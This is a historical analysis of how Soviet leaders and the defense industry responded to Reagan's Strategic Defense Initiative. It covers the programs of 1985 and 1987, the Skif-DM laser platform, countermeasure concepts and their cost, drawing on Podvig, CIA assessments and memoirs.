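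Westwick also points to the Soviet experience of surprise attack. Germany had invaded without warning in June 1941, and many of the men who ran the Soviet armed forces in the 1980s had fought in the war that followed. In May 1985, in an article on the lessons of that war, Marshal Akhromeyev quoted Gorbachev's promise to keep the armed forces strong enough that nobody could take the country by surprise. Soviet intelligence was also running a secret operation, RYaN, to look for signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear first strike. This evidence shows that the fear of surprise attack was real and did not depend on SDI. That fear would have made a weapon that strikes without warning especially frightening, but no published document shows an official citing 1941 as a reason for a particular decision about SDI. Westwick also suggests that Russians had been reading about death rays since Dostoevsky,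 but this is weak evidence.

Many Western analysts thought the main reason was status. In their account, the Soviet Union believed it had earned equality with the United States by 1945, lost it to the atomic bomb, and regained it around 1970 at enormous cost. The country was a superpower mainly because of its nuclear missiles, which Reagan had announced he wanted to make obsolete. Lambeth and Lewis considered this the most likely source of Soviet agitation in the near term. They thought SDI could damage the Soviet Union's standing in the world long before it could stop a missile, whatever technical problems it ran into.

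Soviet leaders talked about parity constantly. Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov said in 1985 that achieving it had taken enormous effort from the Soviet people and that the country would not let anyone upset it. Soviet officials had also accepted the American case against missile defenses when they signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, and they felt some resentment when an American president told them that the case was out of date.

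But such statements are poor evidence that status mattered more than security. When Soviet officers wrote about parity, as FitzGerald shows, they meant the ability to retaliate after a first strike. A Soviet marshal who complained about losing parity may therefore have been making the same argument as the one about 1,500 surviving warheads. American analysts inferred that status came first, partly because they thought the military danger was too remote to explain such loud Soviet protests.

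### How much of the alarm was propaganda

Some of the Soviet criticism of SDI was plainly propaganda. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the Soviet Union "does not develop attack space weapons", although its engineers were already working on a space-based laser. FitzGerald notes that Soviet writers made many of the same charges against almost any American military program, and that they hardly ever mentioned Soviet activities in space.

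The timing of the Soviet campaign against SDI is also suspicious, because by Lambeth and Lewis's account it did not begin in full until more than a year after Reagan's speech. In July 1983 Ustinov gave a long interview about the American threat in which he attacked the MX, the Pershing II and the new cruise missiles but mentioned missile defense only in passing. An article by Akhromeyev a month earlier did not mention it. Soviet propagandists were then trying to keep new American missiles out of Western Europe, and they turned to SDI only after that effort had failed. The delay could also be innocent, since officials in Moscow had not yet grasped how large the program would be.

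FitzGerald tried to separate propaganda from belief by using only major official publications meant for Soviet readers. She and other Western analysts reasoned that the government could not risk misleading its own officers just to confuse foreigners. She found the same themes at every level, from the Politburo to colonels writing in the army newspaper, and they matched what Soviet military writers had been saying since 1977. The second finding is more useful, because an argument already in use six years before SDI was not invented to discredit it, while uniform language in a censored press may show only that everyone had received the same instructions.

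The same test gives a different result with more specialized publications. Officers who worked on air and space defense had the greatest need for accurate information, and their journals showed little alarm about SDI. One article in the Air Force's magazine said that beam weapons in space were "a matter for the very distant future". The monthly journal of the air defense forces published one article on SDI in 1984 and 1985 combined, compared with about a dozen on American cruise missiles and tactical aircraft. These officers apparently regarded SDI as a problem for later decades and had more urgent concerns.

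The Center for Naval Analyses' *Soviet military on SDI (Strategic Defense Initiative)* concluded from a similar review that the Soviets had real concerns and also saw a chance to score propaganda points. That is probably right. The talk of American "impunity" and of instant disarming strikes by laser belongs with the propaganda, because it went well beyond what the technology could support. The narrower claim that a partial defense would weaken Soviet retaliation belongs with the real concerns. It was sound, and American analysts made the same argument about Soviet defenses.

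Propaganda also cannot explain why Soviet leaders kept up the campaign when it was hurting them. Westwick points out that their fixation on SDI strengthened the Americans' bargaining position by making an unbuilt system valuable in negotiations. According to Yonas, Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, later said that the Soviet offer to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 was part of a plan "to crush SDI". The offer was good publicity, but by Yakovlev's account the publicity was a means of stopping the program.

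Former officials disagreed about how seriously the leadership had taken SDI. Vitaly Shlykov, who had worked in military intelligence, claimed that nobody had cared about it or considered a practical response, which is hard to believe given the programs that the leadership approved in July 1985. Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet space industry and later the whole defense industry, called SDI "a bluff and a myth" and accused Gorbachev of using it as an excuse to surrender. But Baklanov despised Gorbachev's reforms, and his industry had received a lot of money to respond to SDI. Roald Sagdeev's remark that the Soviets "overbought" SDI is more credible, because he had argued at the time that the shield would not work. However, the remark comes from a memoir published in 1994, when it was clear that the United States had not built the shield.

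Gorbachev's own doubts are better evidence because he expressed them during the dispute. In March 1986, the month the American physicists briefed the State Department, he asked his advisers whether they should perhaps be less afraid of SDI. He said they could not ignore such a dangerous program, but "we should overcome our obsession with it". His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recorded the conversation in a memoir. Gorbachev had no foreign audience to impress, and he would hardly have told his advisers to overcome a fear they were only pretending to have. Seven months later, at Reykjavik, he still insisted that the United States keep SDI in the laboratory.

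## How the defense industry turned the threat into programs

Gorbachev told his advisers in March 1986 to overcome their obsession with SDI, but his government had already approved a large response to it in July 1985. Engineers and industrial ministers had drawn up the response, and many of its projects were older than Reagan's speech.

### From the design bureau to the decree

The engineering organizations that developed Soviet weapons were called design bureaus. Each specialized in a few kinds of weapon and belonged to an industrial ministry. Before a bureau developed a weapon, research institutes showed that the idea was feasible, according to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. Two ministries mattered most for missile defense. The Ministry of Radio Industry was responsible for interceptor systems, early warning and command networks, and the Ministry of General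 Machine Building made missiles and spacecraft.

Larger projects needed approval from higher authorities. A ministry could order some work itself, and the Military Industrial Commission could approve projects of moderate size. Major programs needed a joint decree of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. Westwick notes that the commission's head was also one of five officials who usually settled Soviet negotiating positions on arms control.

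Many of the officials who judged the industry's proposals had come from the industry. Vitalii Kataev, whose papers are the main source for this history, worked as a designer for fifteen years before joining the Central Committee's defense department, according to the Hoover Institution. Oleg Baklanov rose from engineer to factory manager before running the space industry.

Soviet specialists gave these officials sound advice about SDI, but a ministry that wanted money for lasers could quote that advice in its own support. The CIA's *Soviet SDI Response Options* (1987) describes studies that the Academy of Sciences, the Foreign Ministry and probably the Defense Ministry began shortly after Reagan's speech. The specialists concluded that countering an American defense would be quicker, easier and less risky than copying it. They also listed technologies in which Soviet research was inadequate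 and recommended more work on them. Censors have removed most of the CIA's sources from the released text, but the account fits what Podvig learned about the internal Soviet reports, in which specialists doubted beam weapons and still advised continuing the research.

The ministries wanted money. In a remark quoted by Yonas, M. I. Gerasev, who worked at a Moscow institute that studied the United States, recalled "zealots who greeted Reagan's SDI with open arms" and who expected to be showered with funds. Two chief designers whom Podvig interviewed in 2002 also remembered the industry's enthusiasm. The Ministry of General Machine Building had its own experts to counter Velikhov's. Its central analysis institute, TsNIIMash, employed many of the people whom one Soviet laser scientist called "hotheads" for believing the speculation about American attacks from space.

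Some political and military leaders worried that new missile defenses would make a nuclear crisis more dangerous. Podvig found that this concern had almost no effect, because the defense industry did not normally consider such questions when it chose projects. The worried leaders also had no alternative to propose. Arms talks had resumed only in March 1985, and officials in Washington were openly discussing whether to abandon the 1979 SALT II treaty's limits on offensive weapons. Gorbachev had been in power for four months when the industry's plan reached the leadership, and Westwick writes that he was still trying to appease the national security establishment in early 1986.

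### The decision of July 15, 1985

On July 15, 1985, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved research and development on a layered defense with parts on the ground and in space. They wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed such a defense, but they did not commit to deploying anything.

The Soviet leadership had thus approved roughly what Reagan had, a research program that would let a later government decide. Starting with research in 1985 also suited the Soviet planning system. The CIA believed that Soviet planners expected to put off any major weapons purchases in response to SDI until the 1991–1995 five-year plan. The research kept the ministries busy while the leadership postponed the decision on those expensive purchases.

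The decree was secret. In December, the Los Angeles Times reported, Soviet officials denied planning any "Star Wars" research of their own, which was false.

The decree set up two umbrella programs. The Ministry of Radio Industry received D-20, which covered ground-based defenses. The Ministry of General Machine Building received SK-1000, which covered space-based defenses, anti-satellite weapons, and studies of "space-strike weapons". The table lists the main projects for which Podvig gives an origin or a schedule.

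| Project | Program | Purpose | Origin | Plan in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-135 | D-20 | Defend the Moscow region | Approved in 1978 | Tests in 1987 |
| A-235 | D-20 | Defend major administrative centers and military sites | Approved in 1978 | Draft design by 1988 |
| S-550 | D-20 | Defend especially important sites with movable equipment | Continued a project begun in the early 1960s | Flight tests in 1990 |
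| Sambo | D-20 | Destroy warheads just above a missile silo, apparently with metal rods | Unclear | Tests in 1989 |
| Skif | SK-1000 | Attack satellites with an orbiting laser | Begun in 1976 | A mock-up in orbit in 1986 |
| Naryad-V | SK-1000 | Attack satellites with interceptors launched from the ground | New | Flight tests in 1987 |
| Kamin | SK-1000 | Place mines in orbit near enemy satellites | New | Flight tests in 1992 |

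The most advanced projects were mostly old. Naryad-V was a new anti-satellite weapon, but the Soviet Union had already deployed a ground-launched one, called IS, in the early 1970s. A design bureau of the Ministry of Radio Industry had led the work on IS, whereas Naryad-V gave the Ministry of General Machine Building a weapon entirely under its own control, launched on one of its own missiles.

SK-1000 also included almost every Soviet rocket and satellite program then under way, among them the Mir space station, navigation and communications satellites, and the giant Energia rocket with its space shuttle, Buran. None of these programs needed SDI as a justification. Podvig thinks the ministry bundled them with the anti-SDI work to secure a more reliable supply of money and materials. Soviet cost estimates he found imply that SK-1000 was more than five times as expensive as D-20. Much of the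 difference probably came from rockets and satellites the country would have built anyway.

The work that most resembled SDI was the least advanced. Beam weapons that could destroy missiles in the boost phase, or warheads in space, were only at the research stage, with preliminary reports due between 1987 and 1989.

### The Moscow system

A-135, the centerpiece of D-20, was an improved version of the defense that the ABM Treaty allowed around Moscow. One of its purposes, unrelated to SDI, was to stop Pershing II missiles. Soviet planners wanted it to stop up to 35 of them, and they wanted A-235 to stop up to 80.

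The project moved quickly at first. In February 1987 Gorbachev visited the site of its main radar, at Pushkino near Moscow, and in March the developers began flight tests of the interceptors. Builders finished the radar that October, but the armed forces said the system was not ready for service. They accepted it on an experimental basis in December 1989, and crews installed the interceptors around Moscow between 1990 and 1992.

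Podvig dates the slowdown to 1987, when Soviet estimates of what such defenses could do fell sharply. That year the two governments were also negotiating the removal of the Pershings, which would remove much of the system's purpose. Work on A-135 still continued. The treaty permitted it, so it did not embarrass Soviet negotiators, and it was conventional enough for engineers to build.

### Skif, the orbiting laser

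The history of Skif shows that a project's progress could depend much more on a rocket than on SDI. Skif began in 1976, when a decree ordered a study of weapons that would operate "in space and from space". Gruntman argues in *Laser space battle station Polyus* that the decree contradicted the ABM Treaty, but a feasibility study on paper was still legal.

*Soviet Star Wars*, a Smithsonian magazine article by Dwayne Day and Robert Kennedy, reports that Soviet engineers were working on an answer to a space-based American defense years before Reagan proposed one. It uses research by Konstantin Lantratov, a former press officer in the Russian space industry. The first plan was for stations, which two cosmonauts could visit for up to a week, to shoot down American missiles early in their flight. The Defense Ministry decided that Soviet technology was not good enough for this and gave Skif a different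 target, American anti-missile satellites, although none existed and the United States had not approved any. A sister project, Kaskad, would attack the same hypothetical satellites with small missiles.

By 1984 Skif still had no laser because the one its designers had counted on was too big and heavy for existing rockets to launch. So in August the Ministry of General Machine Building ordered a demonstration spacecraft, Skif-D, that would use the carbon dioxide laser engineers had already flown on a transport aircraft. The government approved the change in December and put off choosing a laser for the real weapon until 1986.

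Day and Kennedy say Reagan's speech pushed Skif from laboratory work to flight hardware. Podvig is more cautious, having found no document linking the 1984 decision to SDI. He thinks the most likely reason for the decision was that Energia, a rocket big enough to carry Skif, was nearly ready. SDI probably made it easier for the industry to ask for such a weapon. But Energia alone could explain the timing, though not why the government wanted an orbiting laser, a goal that dates to 1976.

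Engineers were preparing the Energia rocket for a first flight in 1986, but its intended cargo, the Buran shuttle, was late, so Skif's designers offered to supply a replacement. The July 1985 decision gave them about a year to build the spacecraft, even though it would be only a mock-up. They called it Skif-DM, and it later became known as Polyus, one of two names technicians painted on its side.

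More than 70 firms worked on the Skif spacecraft at one point, and many of the same people were also building Buran. To save time, the engineers used parts from Buran and from a canceled military space station. Skif-DM was 37 meters long and weighed about 80 tons. It had no laser weapon, but the engineers gradually added equipment for testing parts of one:

- A radar and a low-power laser would practice aiming at inflatable balloons released from the spacecraft.
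- A venting system would release gas in balanced streams, because the exhaust from a large gas laser would otherwise push the spacecraft off its aim.

The engineers also disguised the venting test. American analysts might have recognized a cloud of carbon dioxide as laser exhaust, so the engineers substituted xenon and krypton to make the flight look like a scientific study of the upper atmosphere.

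Preparing the launch pad took longer than planned, and the flight slipped into 1987. By then Gorbachev had demanded at the Reykjavik summit that the United States keep SDI in the laboratory, and Skif-DM would have carried out the kind of test in orbit that he was asking Reagan not to conduct. In February 1987 the flight's state commission canceled the balloon targets, the tracking and the simulated laser exhaust. Day and Kennedy date the order to January and credit Gorbachev's allies in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. That February the Central Committee was also discussing what kinds of tests in space an agreement with the United States should allow.

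Gorbachev visited the launch site, Baikonur, in May, a few days before the flight. General Zavalishin, who was showing him around, asked permission to resume tests of anti-satellite weapons and promised to conceal them. By the general's account on RussianSpaceWeb, Gorbachev gave a long and confused explanation, then firmly refused. Boris Gubanov, the chief designer of Energia, urged Gorbachev to stay for the launch, but Lev Zaikov, a senior party official, said Gorbachev could not. If the launch failed, people would say that even the general secretary had been unable to help, and if it succeeded, they would say that he was stepping up the arms race.

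Yonas writes that Gorbachev at first forbade the launch and relented after an evening briefing by Baklanov. His chronology is unreliable, since he places the visit shortly after the Reykjavik summit, though it took place seven months later. But Podvig also found that the Politburo approved the flight only at the last moment.

Energia lifted off on May 15, 1987, and worked perfectly. Skif-DM was launched with its engines facing forward, so after separating from the rocket it had to turn 180 degrees before firing them. It needed only another 60 meters per second to reach orbit. Because of a software error, it kept turning, fired its engines in the wrong direction and fell into the Pacific. In a statement reprinted in *The Polyus's flight*, the official news agency TASS announced the launch and the loss of the payload but described the rocket's purpose as scientific.

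According to the Soviet record, the only laser on Skif-DM was a weak one for aiming, and the Politburo had made the project a top priority in January 1986. Later writers have exaggerated the project. Arms Control Wonk's *Polyus Skif* quotes the space writer James Oberg as saying, contrary to this record, that a working particle beam was believed to have been aboard and that the military had planned the launch without telling Gorbachev.

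Day and Kennedy say that at the time of Reykjavik the Soviet Union was closer than the United States to fielding a weapon in space. That is fair for the rocket and the spacecraft's body, but Soviet engineers did not have the weapon to put inside. They planned to fly the borrowed laser in 1988, but Podvig writes that even this type of laser could not have been used against satellites. The aircraft program behind it had also suffered a setback. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets' Flying Laser Weapon Lab Destroyed* (1986) carried a report that a fire had destroyed the country's only flying laser laboratory.

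By September 1987 all work on the next Skif spacecraft had stopped, though nobody had formally canceled the project. Soviet officials seldom ended a weapons program by decree and usually let its money and political support run out. Podvig found no sign that the other beam-weapon projects in SK-1000 continued after 1987.

### Kontakt and the habit of matching

The Soviet government approved Kontakt, an air-launched anti-satellite weapon, on November 27, 1984, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon. A modified MiG-31 fighter would carry a rocket high into the atmosphere and launch it at satellites up to 600 kilometers above the earth.

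The industry justified Kontakt, a Soviet anti-satellite weapon, with what Podvig calls a "proven argument", that the Soviet Union had to have what the United States had. The American weapon it cited was not part of SDI, and the industry did not claim that it was. Officials kept Kontakt in a separate category even when ministries were promoting other anti-satellite weapons as answers to SDI. The case suggests that the industry could win approval for a new weapon in 1984 without mentioning SDI.

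The Soviet response took much longer to stop than to start. Congress halted further American tests against satellites in 1985, but Soviet work on the Kontakt interceptor continued until at least 1989, as Podvig notes in the earlier version of his study. It never reached a flight test.

### The cost to the Soviet economy

Some historians and former officials believe that the effort to match SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Yonas quotes, wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". Nikolai Mikhailov, who took over the leading Soviet missile-defense organization in 1987, made a similar argument. In Gruntman's translation, he said that the two ministries had won approval for "exceptionally ambitious programs" that mostly repeated the American ones. He thought that these programs, coming when shops were empty, were the last drop in an already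 full sea of problems.

Mikhailov was well placed to know what the programs contained, and Podvig's documents support his account of the imitation. But he gave no figures for the cost. Velikhov and Sagdeev rejected the idea that SDI had caused the Soviet collapse, and Sagdeev called it "nonsense".

Podvig concludes that the response probably put no measurable strain on the economy. The most expensive items in D-20 and SK-1000 were already under way and needed no additional resources when the ministries relabeled them. Most of the other projects never got beyond paper studies, and those that did were among the cheapest. The Soviet Union had started building Buran to match the American space shuttle, so counting Energia and Buran as a response to SDI would greatly overstate the burden. Yonas cites a cost for the two of 16.5 billion rubles over 18 years, with work at 1,200 industrial sites.

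American intelligence supports Podvig on the main point. In November 1987 the CIA had no evidence of major new investment or weapons purchases in response to SDI, and it noted that research and development usually needs far fewer people and materials than production. It did have a report that funding for "space defense" research had risen fivefold in 1984, but according to the same report, total spending on science and technology had not changed, so the money must have come from other research.

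The Soviet Union had also long spent heavily on strategic defense. The CIA's *The Soviets and SDI* estimated that for two decades this spending had about equaled spending on strategic offensive forces, though the paper called such estimates "not particularly reliable".

The CIA estimated that deploying a nationwide network of 3,200 ground-based interceptors would cost about 50 billion rubles, more than the Soviet Union had spent on buying all its strategic defenses, including those against aircraft, in the previous ten years. It also expected that a large response would compete with Gorbachev's plans to modernize industry, because both needed scarce microelectronics and advanced machine tools. The July 1985 decision postponed the expense of deployment, and the Soviet Union never incurred it.

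Podvig's case is weaker on burdens other than hardware. The CIA heard in 1986 that the Soviet government was sending top graduates of some technical schools to work on countering SDI, and the engineers who rushed to finish Skif-DM could have worked on something else. Nobody has measured that loss. Leaders might also have changed course because they feared future costs, even if present ones were small. But Kataev's notes suggest that officials in the defense department began to focus on the efficiency of military spending only in the second half of 1987, after they had approved the main programs and when work on Skif was ending.

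## How the Soviet Union planned to defeat a defense cheaply

On October 14, 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement, the Politburo met in Moscow to discuss it. Gorbachev said the Americans hoped to exhaust the Soviet economy with an arms race and gain military superiority through SDI, according to top-secret working notes of the session (Politburo of the CC CPSU, 1986). "They do not know what would our response be to the SDI," he said. He asked for special attention to that response and opposed any cut in defense spending. The same day, he said on television that the country would answer SDI if necessary (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Says He Will Answer 'Star Wars' if Necessary*).

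The notes do not mention any particular countermeasure. In the formal request, which Podvig found in a later Politburo record, the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defense what nuclear forces the country should keep if the two sides agreed on reductions. It also asked the military and the defense industry for proposals to "accelerate the work on countermeasures" against a layered American defense, especially the part in space. The two requests were connected because a smaller missile force would have more trouble getting through a defense.

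The Politburo was asking for an asymmetric response, meaning cheaper ways to defeat the American program instead of a Soviet copy of it. Westwick notes that Soviet scientists had quickly pointed to spinning missiles, faster-burning engines and decoys as ways around SDI. But until Reykjavik, work on such measures had been split among separate projects, and the industry's main proposal had been the large symmetric program of July 1985.

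### The programs of 1987

The Defense Council, a small group of leaders who oversaw military policy, heard the results in July 1987. Soon afterward the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two programs. Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") would help Soviet missiles survive an attack and get through a defense, while Kontseptsiya-R ("concept R") would develop weapons to attack the defense's satellites. The two ministries that had divided the 1985 program divided the work again, with General Machine Building taking the missiles and Radio Industry taking the anti-satellite weapons.

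Protivodeystviye apparently grew out of SP-2000, an earlier program to modernize the whole Soviet nuclear force and its command system. Under SP-2000, designers would first make quick improvements to existing missiles and then study more ambitious ones. They expected to finish draft designs in 1988 or 1989 but had set no dates for flight tests. SP-2000 also included weapons that would avoid a ballistic missile defense, such as low-flying cruise missiles that were harder to see on radar. One project, Podzol, would have put long-range cruise missiles on heavy transport helicopters.

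Kontseptsiya-R brought together the Ministry of Radio Industry's anti-satellite weapons, two of which had been under development since at least 1984. The ministry added its other space projects, including new early-warning satellites and a better network for tracking objects in orbit. As in 1985, a new program served to justify existing projects. These, however, were much easier to build than orbiting lasers. Podvig found that most relied on proven technology, and by 1987 Soviet specialists also knew far more about what the American systems were supposed to do.

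### Countermeasures and their cost in payload

In 1985 Huber sorted possible Soviet countermeasures into three groups: attacking the defense, protecting the missiles, and giving the defense too many targets. The Soviet programs included all three. The payload figures below are Carter's and refer mostly to a missile like the American MX, which carried ten warheads.

| Countermeasure | What it works against | What it does not stop | Cost in payload |
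|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-burning engines | Almost every boost-phase weapon | Later layers of the defense | About 25 percent |
| Heat-absorbing coating | Lasers that burn through the missile's skin | Interceptors that collide with the missile | More than 1,000 kilograms, or several warheads |
| Spinning the missile | Lasers that burn through the skin | Interceptors and single powerful pulses | No estimate |
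| Decoy rockets | Weapons that attack missiles one at a time | An X-ray laser with enough beams for every target | None, but each decoy needs its own rocket |
| Lightweight decoys | Sensors that look for warheads in space | Sensors that watch objects slow down in the air | Negligible |
| Maneuvering or gliding warheads | Interceptors that rely on a predictable path | Boost-phase weapons | No estimate |
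| Anti-satellite weapons | Sensors and weapons in orbit | Interceptors based on the ground | None, because other rockets carry them |

Faster engines shorten the boost phase and end it at a lower altitude. The Soviet SS-18, which used liquid fuel, burned for about five minutes and was 300 to 400 kilometers up when its engines stopped. A fast-burning missile with solid fuel could finish burning at 80 to 90 kilometers, where there is still enough air to protect it from a neutral particle beam.

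Because the air there is also too thick for accurate aiming or light decoys, the bus would need another 10 to 15 seconds, at altitudes of 90 to 110 kilometers, to finish its work. Carter proposed replacing the single bus with several "microbuses" carrying one or two warheads each. The defense would then have to hit several targets instead of one in those few seconds.

A heat-absorbing coating burns away under a laser, carrying off heat before it reaches the metal underneath. Carter estimated that one gram on each square centimeter would double or triple the energy a missile could withstand. Spinning the missile spreads the beam around its body, so each spot is in the beam only about a third of the time, which could triple the missile's resistance again. With both measures, a laser might have to hold its beam on the missile nine times as long, or fire from a third as far away. Carter warned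 that spinning might help less, because heating a missile all the way around could weaken it in other ways.

Decoys are harder to use in the boost phase than in space, because only another rocket can imitate a missile's exhaust flame. But a decoy rocket needs no warhead, precise guidance or silo. If the Soviet Union put one beside each of its 1,400 missiles, the United States might have to double its number of satellites. Small reflectors would be cheaper. A laser with a narrow beam needs a second, weaker laser to locate the missile's body. Reflectors on booms or small rockets would send back bright glints of the weaker laser's light, which could draw the main beam away from the missile.

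### What a shorter boost phase does to the defense

The formula for the number of laser satellites needed, *N* = (*M* × *t*) / (*T* × *f*), shows why Soviet designers wanted faster engines. Cutting the time available for attacking the missiles, *T*, from 300 seconds to 100 triples the number of satellites. In Carter's main example, with 1,400 missiles (*M*), 1.7 seconds of laser fire for each (*t*), and 3 of every 32 satellites within reach (*f*), the United States would need about 85 satellites against the slower missiles and about 254 against the faster ones.

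This assumes that the lasers can fire from the moment of launch. If they cannot fire for the first 30 seconds, as Carter expected, shortening the boost phase cuts the firing time from 270 seconds to 70 and raises the number of satellites needed from 94 to 363. The increase is then nearly fourfold, because the same delay takes up a larger share of a short boost phase than of a long one.

The formula can also exaggerate the Soviet advantage. If the United States spread its satellites evenly, the square-root rule would apply, and a boost phase one-third as long would require only about 1.7 times as many satellites. The Soviet Union could remove most of this benefit by basing its missiles close together.

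More importantly, the formula assumes a simultaneous launch. If the missiles took off over ten minutes or more, new satellites would come into range during the attack. Soviet leaders were most worried about having to retaliate with a small, scattered attack after an American first strike. Against such an attack, a fairly small number of lasers could do far more damage than the formula predicts. Faster engines would still help each missile escape, but a large attack also required enough missiles and commanders to survive the first strike.

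The formula also doesn't work for interceptors, which have to fly to their targets. With a third of the time, an interceptor can fly only a third as far and cover a ninth of the area. The United States would need at least nine times as many interceptors in orbit to counter missiles based close together. Carter had shown that no number of interceptors would be enough against the fastest-burning missiles.

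### The modular missile

Soviet designers also studied a way to give the defense more targets without building more missiles. An ordinary missile carries all its warheads together until its last engine burns out, so a single hit before then destroys them all. The "modular missile" would have had one first stage and several small second stages, which would separate early and continue on their own. The SS-18 would have carried eight second stages, and the SS-24, a newer solid-fuel missile, between five and ten.

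The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s in the early 1980s. If it had launched the same number of modular versions together, a defense would have faced 308 targets at first and 2,464 once the first stages fell away. A laser that had to hold its beam on each target would have needed eight times as long to destroy them all. The designers apparently timed the separation with particular American weapons in mind. A Soviet poster that Podvig reproduces compares the missiles' performance with the lowest altitudes at which interceptors, X-ray lasers and chemical lasers could hit them.

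According to the project's estimates, the change would have greatly improved the missiles' chances without a significant loss of payload. That seems optimistic, since each second stage would need its own engine and some means of steering. The Soviet Union never built the missile, so the estimate was never tested.

### Reaching the target and surviving on the ground

After a missile's engines stop, a defense has to track much fainter objects. In space, a light balloon and a heavy warhead travel along the same path, so a missile can release many balloons that the defense must distinguish from warheads. SP-2000 also included research on warheads that would be harder to detect and on ways to blind the defense's sensors. According to Carter, a laser could dazzle an optical sensor, and a single nuclear explosion could make the upper atmosphere glow across a radius of 100 kilometers for more than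 a minute, hiding targets from infrared sensors.

A maneuvering warhead changes direction to evade interceptors, which rely on predicting where their target will be. In the Homing Overlay test, the interceptor's computer made this prediction, and the target stayed on course. A change of direction makes the prediction wrong, and an interceptor that detects the change too late may not have enough fuel to correct its path.

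A gliding warhead returns to the upper atmosphere early and flies through it for most of its journey. This lets it avoid interceptors built to work in space, and ground radars detect it later because it stays low. Heat protection and steering add weight, though Podvig doesn't say how much. Gliding does not protect the rocket that launches the warhead, so it was a better answer to the later layers of a defense than to the boost-phase weapons that made SDI new.

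Protivodeystviye also dealt with an American first strike, which threatened many more Soviet warheads than a defense did. Soviet planners considered moving SS-24s among many shelters, so that the United States would not know which to attack. They also considered placing silos for small new missiles only 0.5 to 1 kilometer apart, instead of the usual 6 to 10, so that the first American explosions might disable the warheads that followed. They planned to strengthen the SS-18 silos to withstand 300 atmospheres, and to protect all these sites with a short-range defense called Mozyr. The Americans had considered similar shelters and closely spaced silos for the MX missile.

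### Attacking the satellites

Kontseptsiya-R contained three anti-satellite weapons. IS-MU was an improved version of the interceptor the Soviet Union had deployed in the early 1970s. Kontakt was a rocket carried by a MiG-31 fighter. Amulet would have given the Moscow missile defense a nonnuclear interceptor that could hit satellites in low orbit, but its designers did not expect to finish even a draft before 1989.

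These weapons would have been more useful against some American systems than others. Kontakt could reach satellites up to 600 kilometers above the earth, so it could not have hit the lasers in Carter's example, which orbited at 1,000 kilometers. Interceptors from Naryad-V, a project in the SK-1000 program of 1985, could attack satellites at 35,000 kilometers, roughly the height at which warning satellites watch for missile launches.

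Timing was a weakness of the anti-satellite plan. Soviet specialists estimated that a Naryad-V interceptor would take 30 minutes to seven hours to reach its target, but an American missile could reach the Soviet Union in about 30 minutes. If Soviet leaders waited for warning, most of the defense's satellites would still be working when the surviving Soviet missiles took off. To clear a path in time, they would have had to shoot at the satellites before the nuclear war began, which could make a crisis more dangerous.

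Carter described faster methods, such as launching X-ray lasers seconds before the main Soviet attack and firing them from the edge of the atmosphere at satellites up to 10,000 kilometers away, if such lasers could be made to work. A slower method was to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude in peacetime, which would add radiation to the belts around the earth and gradually ruin the electronics of satellites passing through them. American designers could respond to each threat with armor, decoys or escorts. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the defense's survival would depend heavily on a continuing contest between weapons and countermeasures.

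### What the Soviet planners thought it would cost

Podvig found Soviet cost estimates from the time among Kataev's papers. By these estimates, Kontseptsiya-R as a whole cost about 5 percent as much as D-20, the program of ground-based defenses, and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000, the program of space-based systems.

The comparison with D-20 is more useful because SK-1000 included many expensive projects that had little to do with missile defense. But the 5 percent figure excludes Naryad-V, which belonged to SK-1000, and all the work on missiles in Protivodeystviye. Because it describes a development program, it probably also excludes the cost of deploying interceptors in large numbers.

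Podvig (2013) claimed more broadly that, by Soviet estimates, countermeasures would cost at most 5 percent as much as the Soviet Union's own SDI-like program. His later study supports this figure only for Kontseptsiya-R. It is still reasonable to conclude that countermeasures would have cost much less than such a program, since most of the projects modified weapons the Soviet Union already had.

### Why most of the plans stayed on paper

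The Soviet Union carried out none of the measures in Protivodeystviye. Podvig explains that planners had designed them mainly in case talks on reducing offensive weapons failed or the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Neither happened while the Soviet Union existed.

The schedule for new missiles was another reason to wait. The Soviet Union had begun replacing its strategic weapons around 1983, and adding faster engines or multiple second stages would have disrupted that work. Designers could instead build the changes into the generation due in the mid-1990s, still in time to meet any large American defense. The plans gave Soviet leaders some confidence that they could respond in time without paying for it immediately.

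Money and political support were scarce by early 1990, when the senior party official Lev Zaikov held meetings to review the remaining projects. The expensive beam weapons had largely disappeared. Three projects reached flight tests by the end of that year: IS-MU, Naryad-V and a gliding warhead called Albatros.

### What outlived the Soviet Union

IS-MU survived several attempts to cancel it. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry wanted to give it up to strengthen the Soviet position in negotiations. The industry replied that the country would need it to destroy SDI satellites, or at least to bargain with. The armed forces accepted it for service in April 1991, and Russia retired it in August 1993.

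Naryad-V's designers tested its interceptor once, on a suborbital flight in November 1990. They planned to launch it on ordinary SS-19 missiles from existing silos, and officials at one point discussed deploying as many as a hundred. Podvig found no later anti-satellite tests, but engineers turned Naryad-V's upper stage into a space booster, Briz-K. In 2017 he thought Russia could probably revive the weapon.

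Albatros began in February 1987 as a complete new missile with a gliding warhead. Its design bureau, NPO Mashinostroyeniya, was the only Soviet missile bureau without a long-range missile in development, and it pursued Albatros to get one. The government canceled the missile in September 1989 but let the bureau keep developing the glider, which flew twice in 1990 and again in 1991 and 1992.

Two other bureaus took over the missile work and began designing a single-warhead missile called Universal. Yuzhnoye, in Ukraine, had a silo-based prototype ready for testing by 1991 but never launched it. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology finished the missile as Topol-M. Russia put the first two in silos in 1997 and accepted the first regiment of mobile launchers in 2006.

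Some American analysts hoped that a defense would push the Soviet Union away from large missiles with many warheads and toward small ones with a single warhead, which they considered less tempting targets for a first strike. Topol-M seems to fit that hope, but the Soviet Union already had a mobile single-warhead missile, Topol, and also kept the SS-18. Podvig argues that SDI encouraged Soviet investment in missiles by giving designers a reason to propose new ones.

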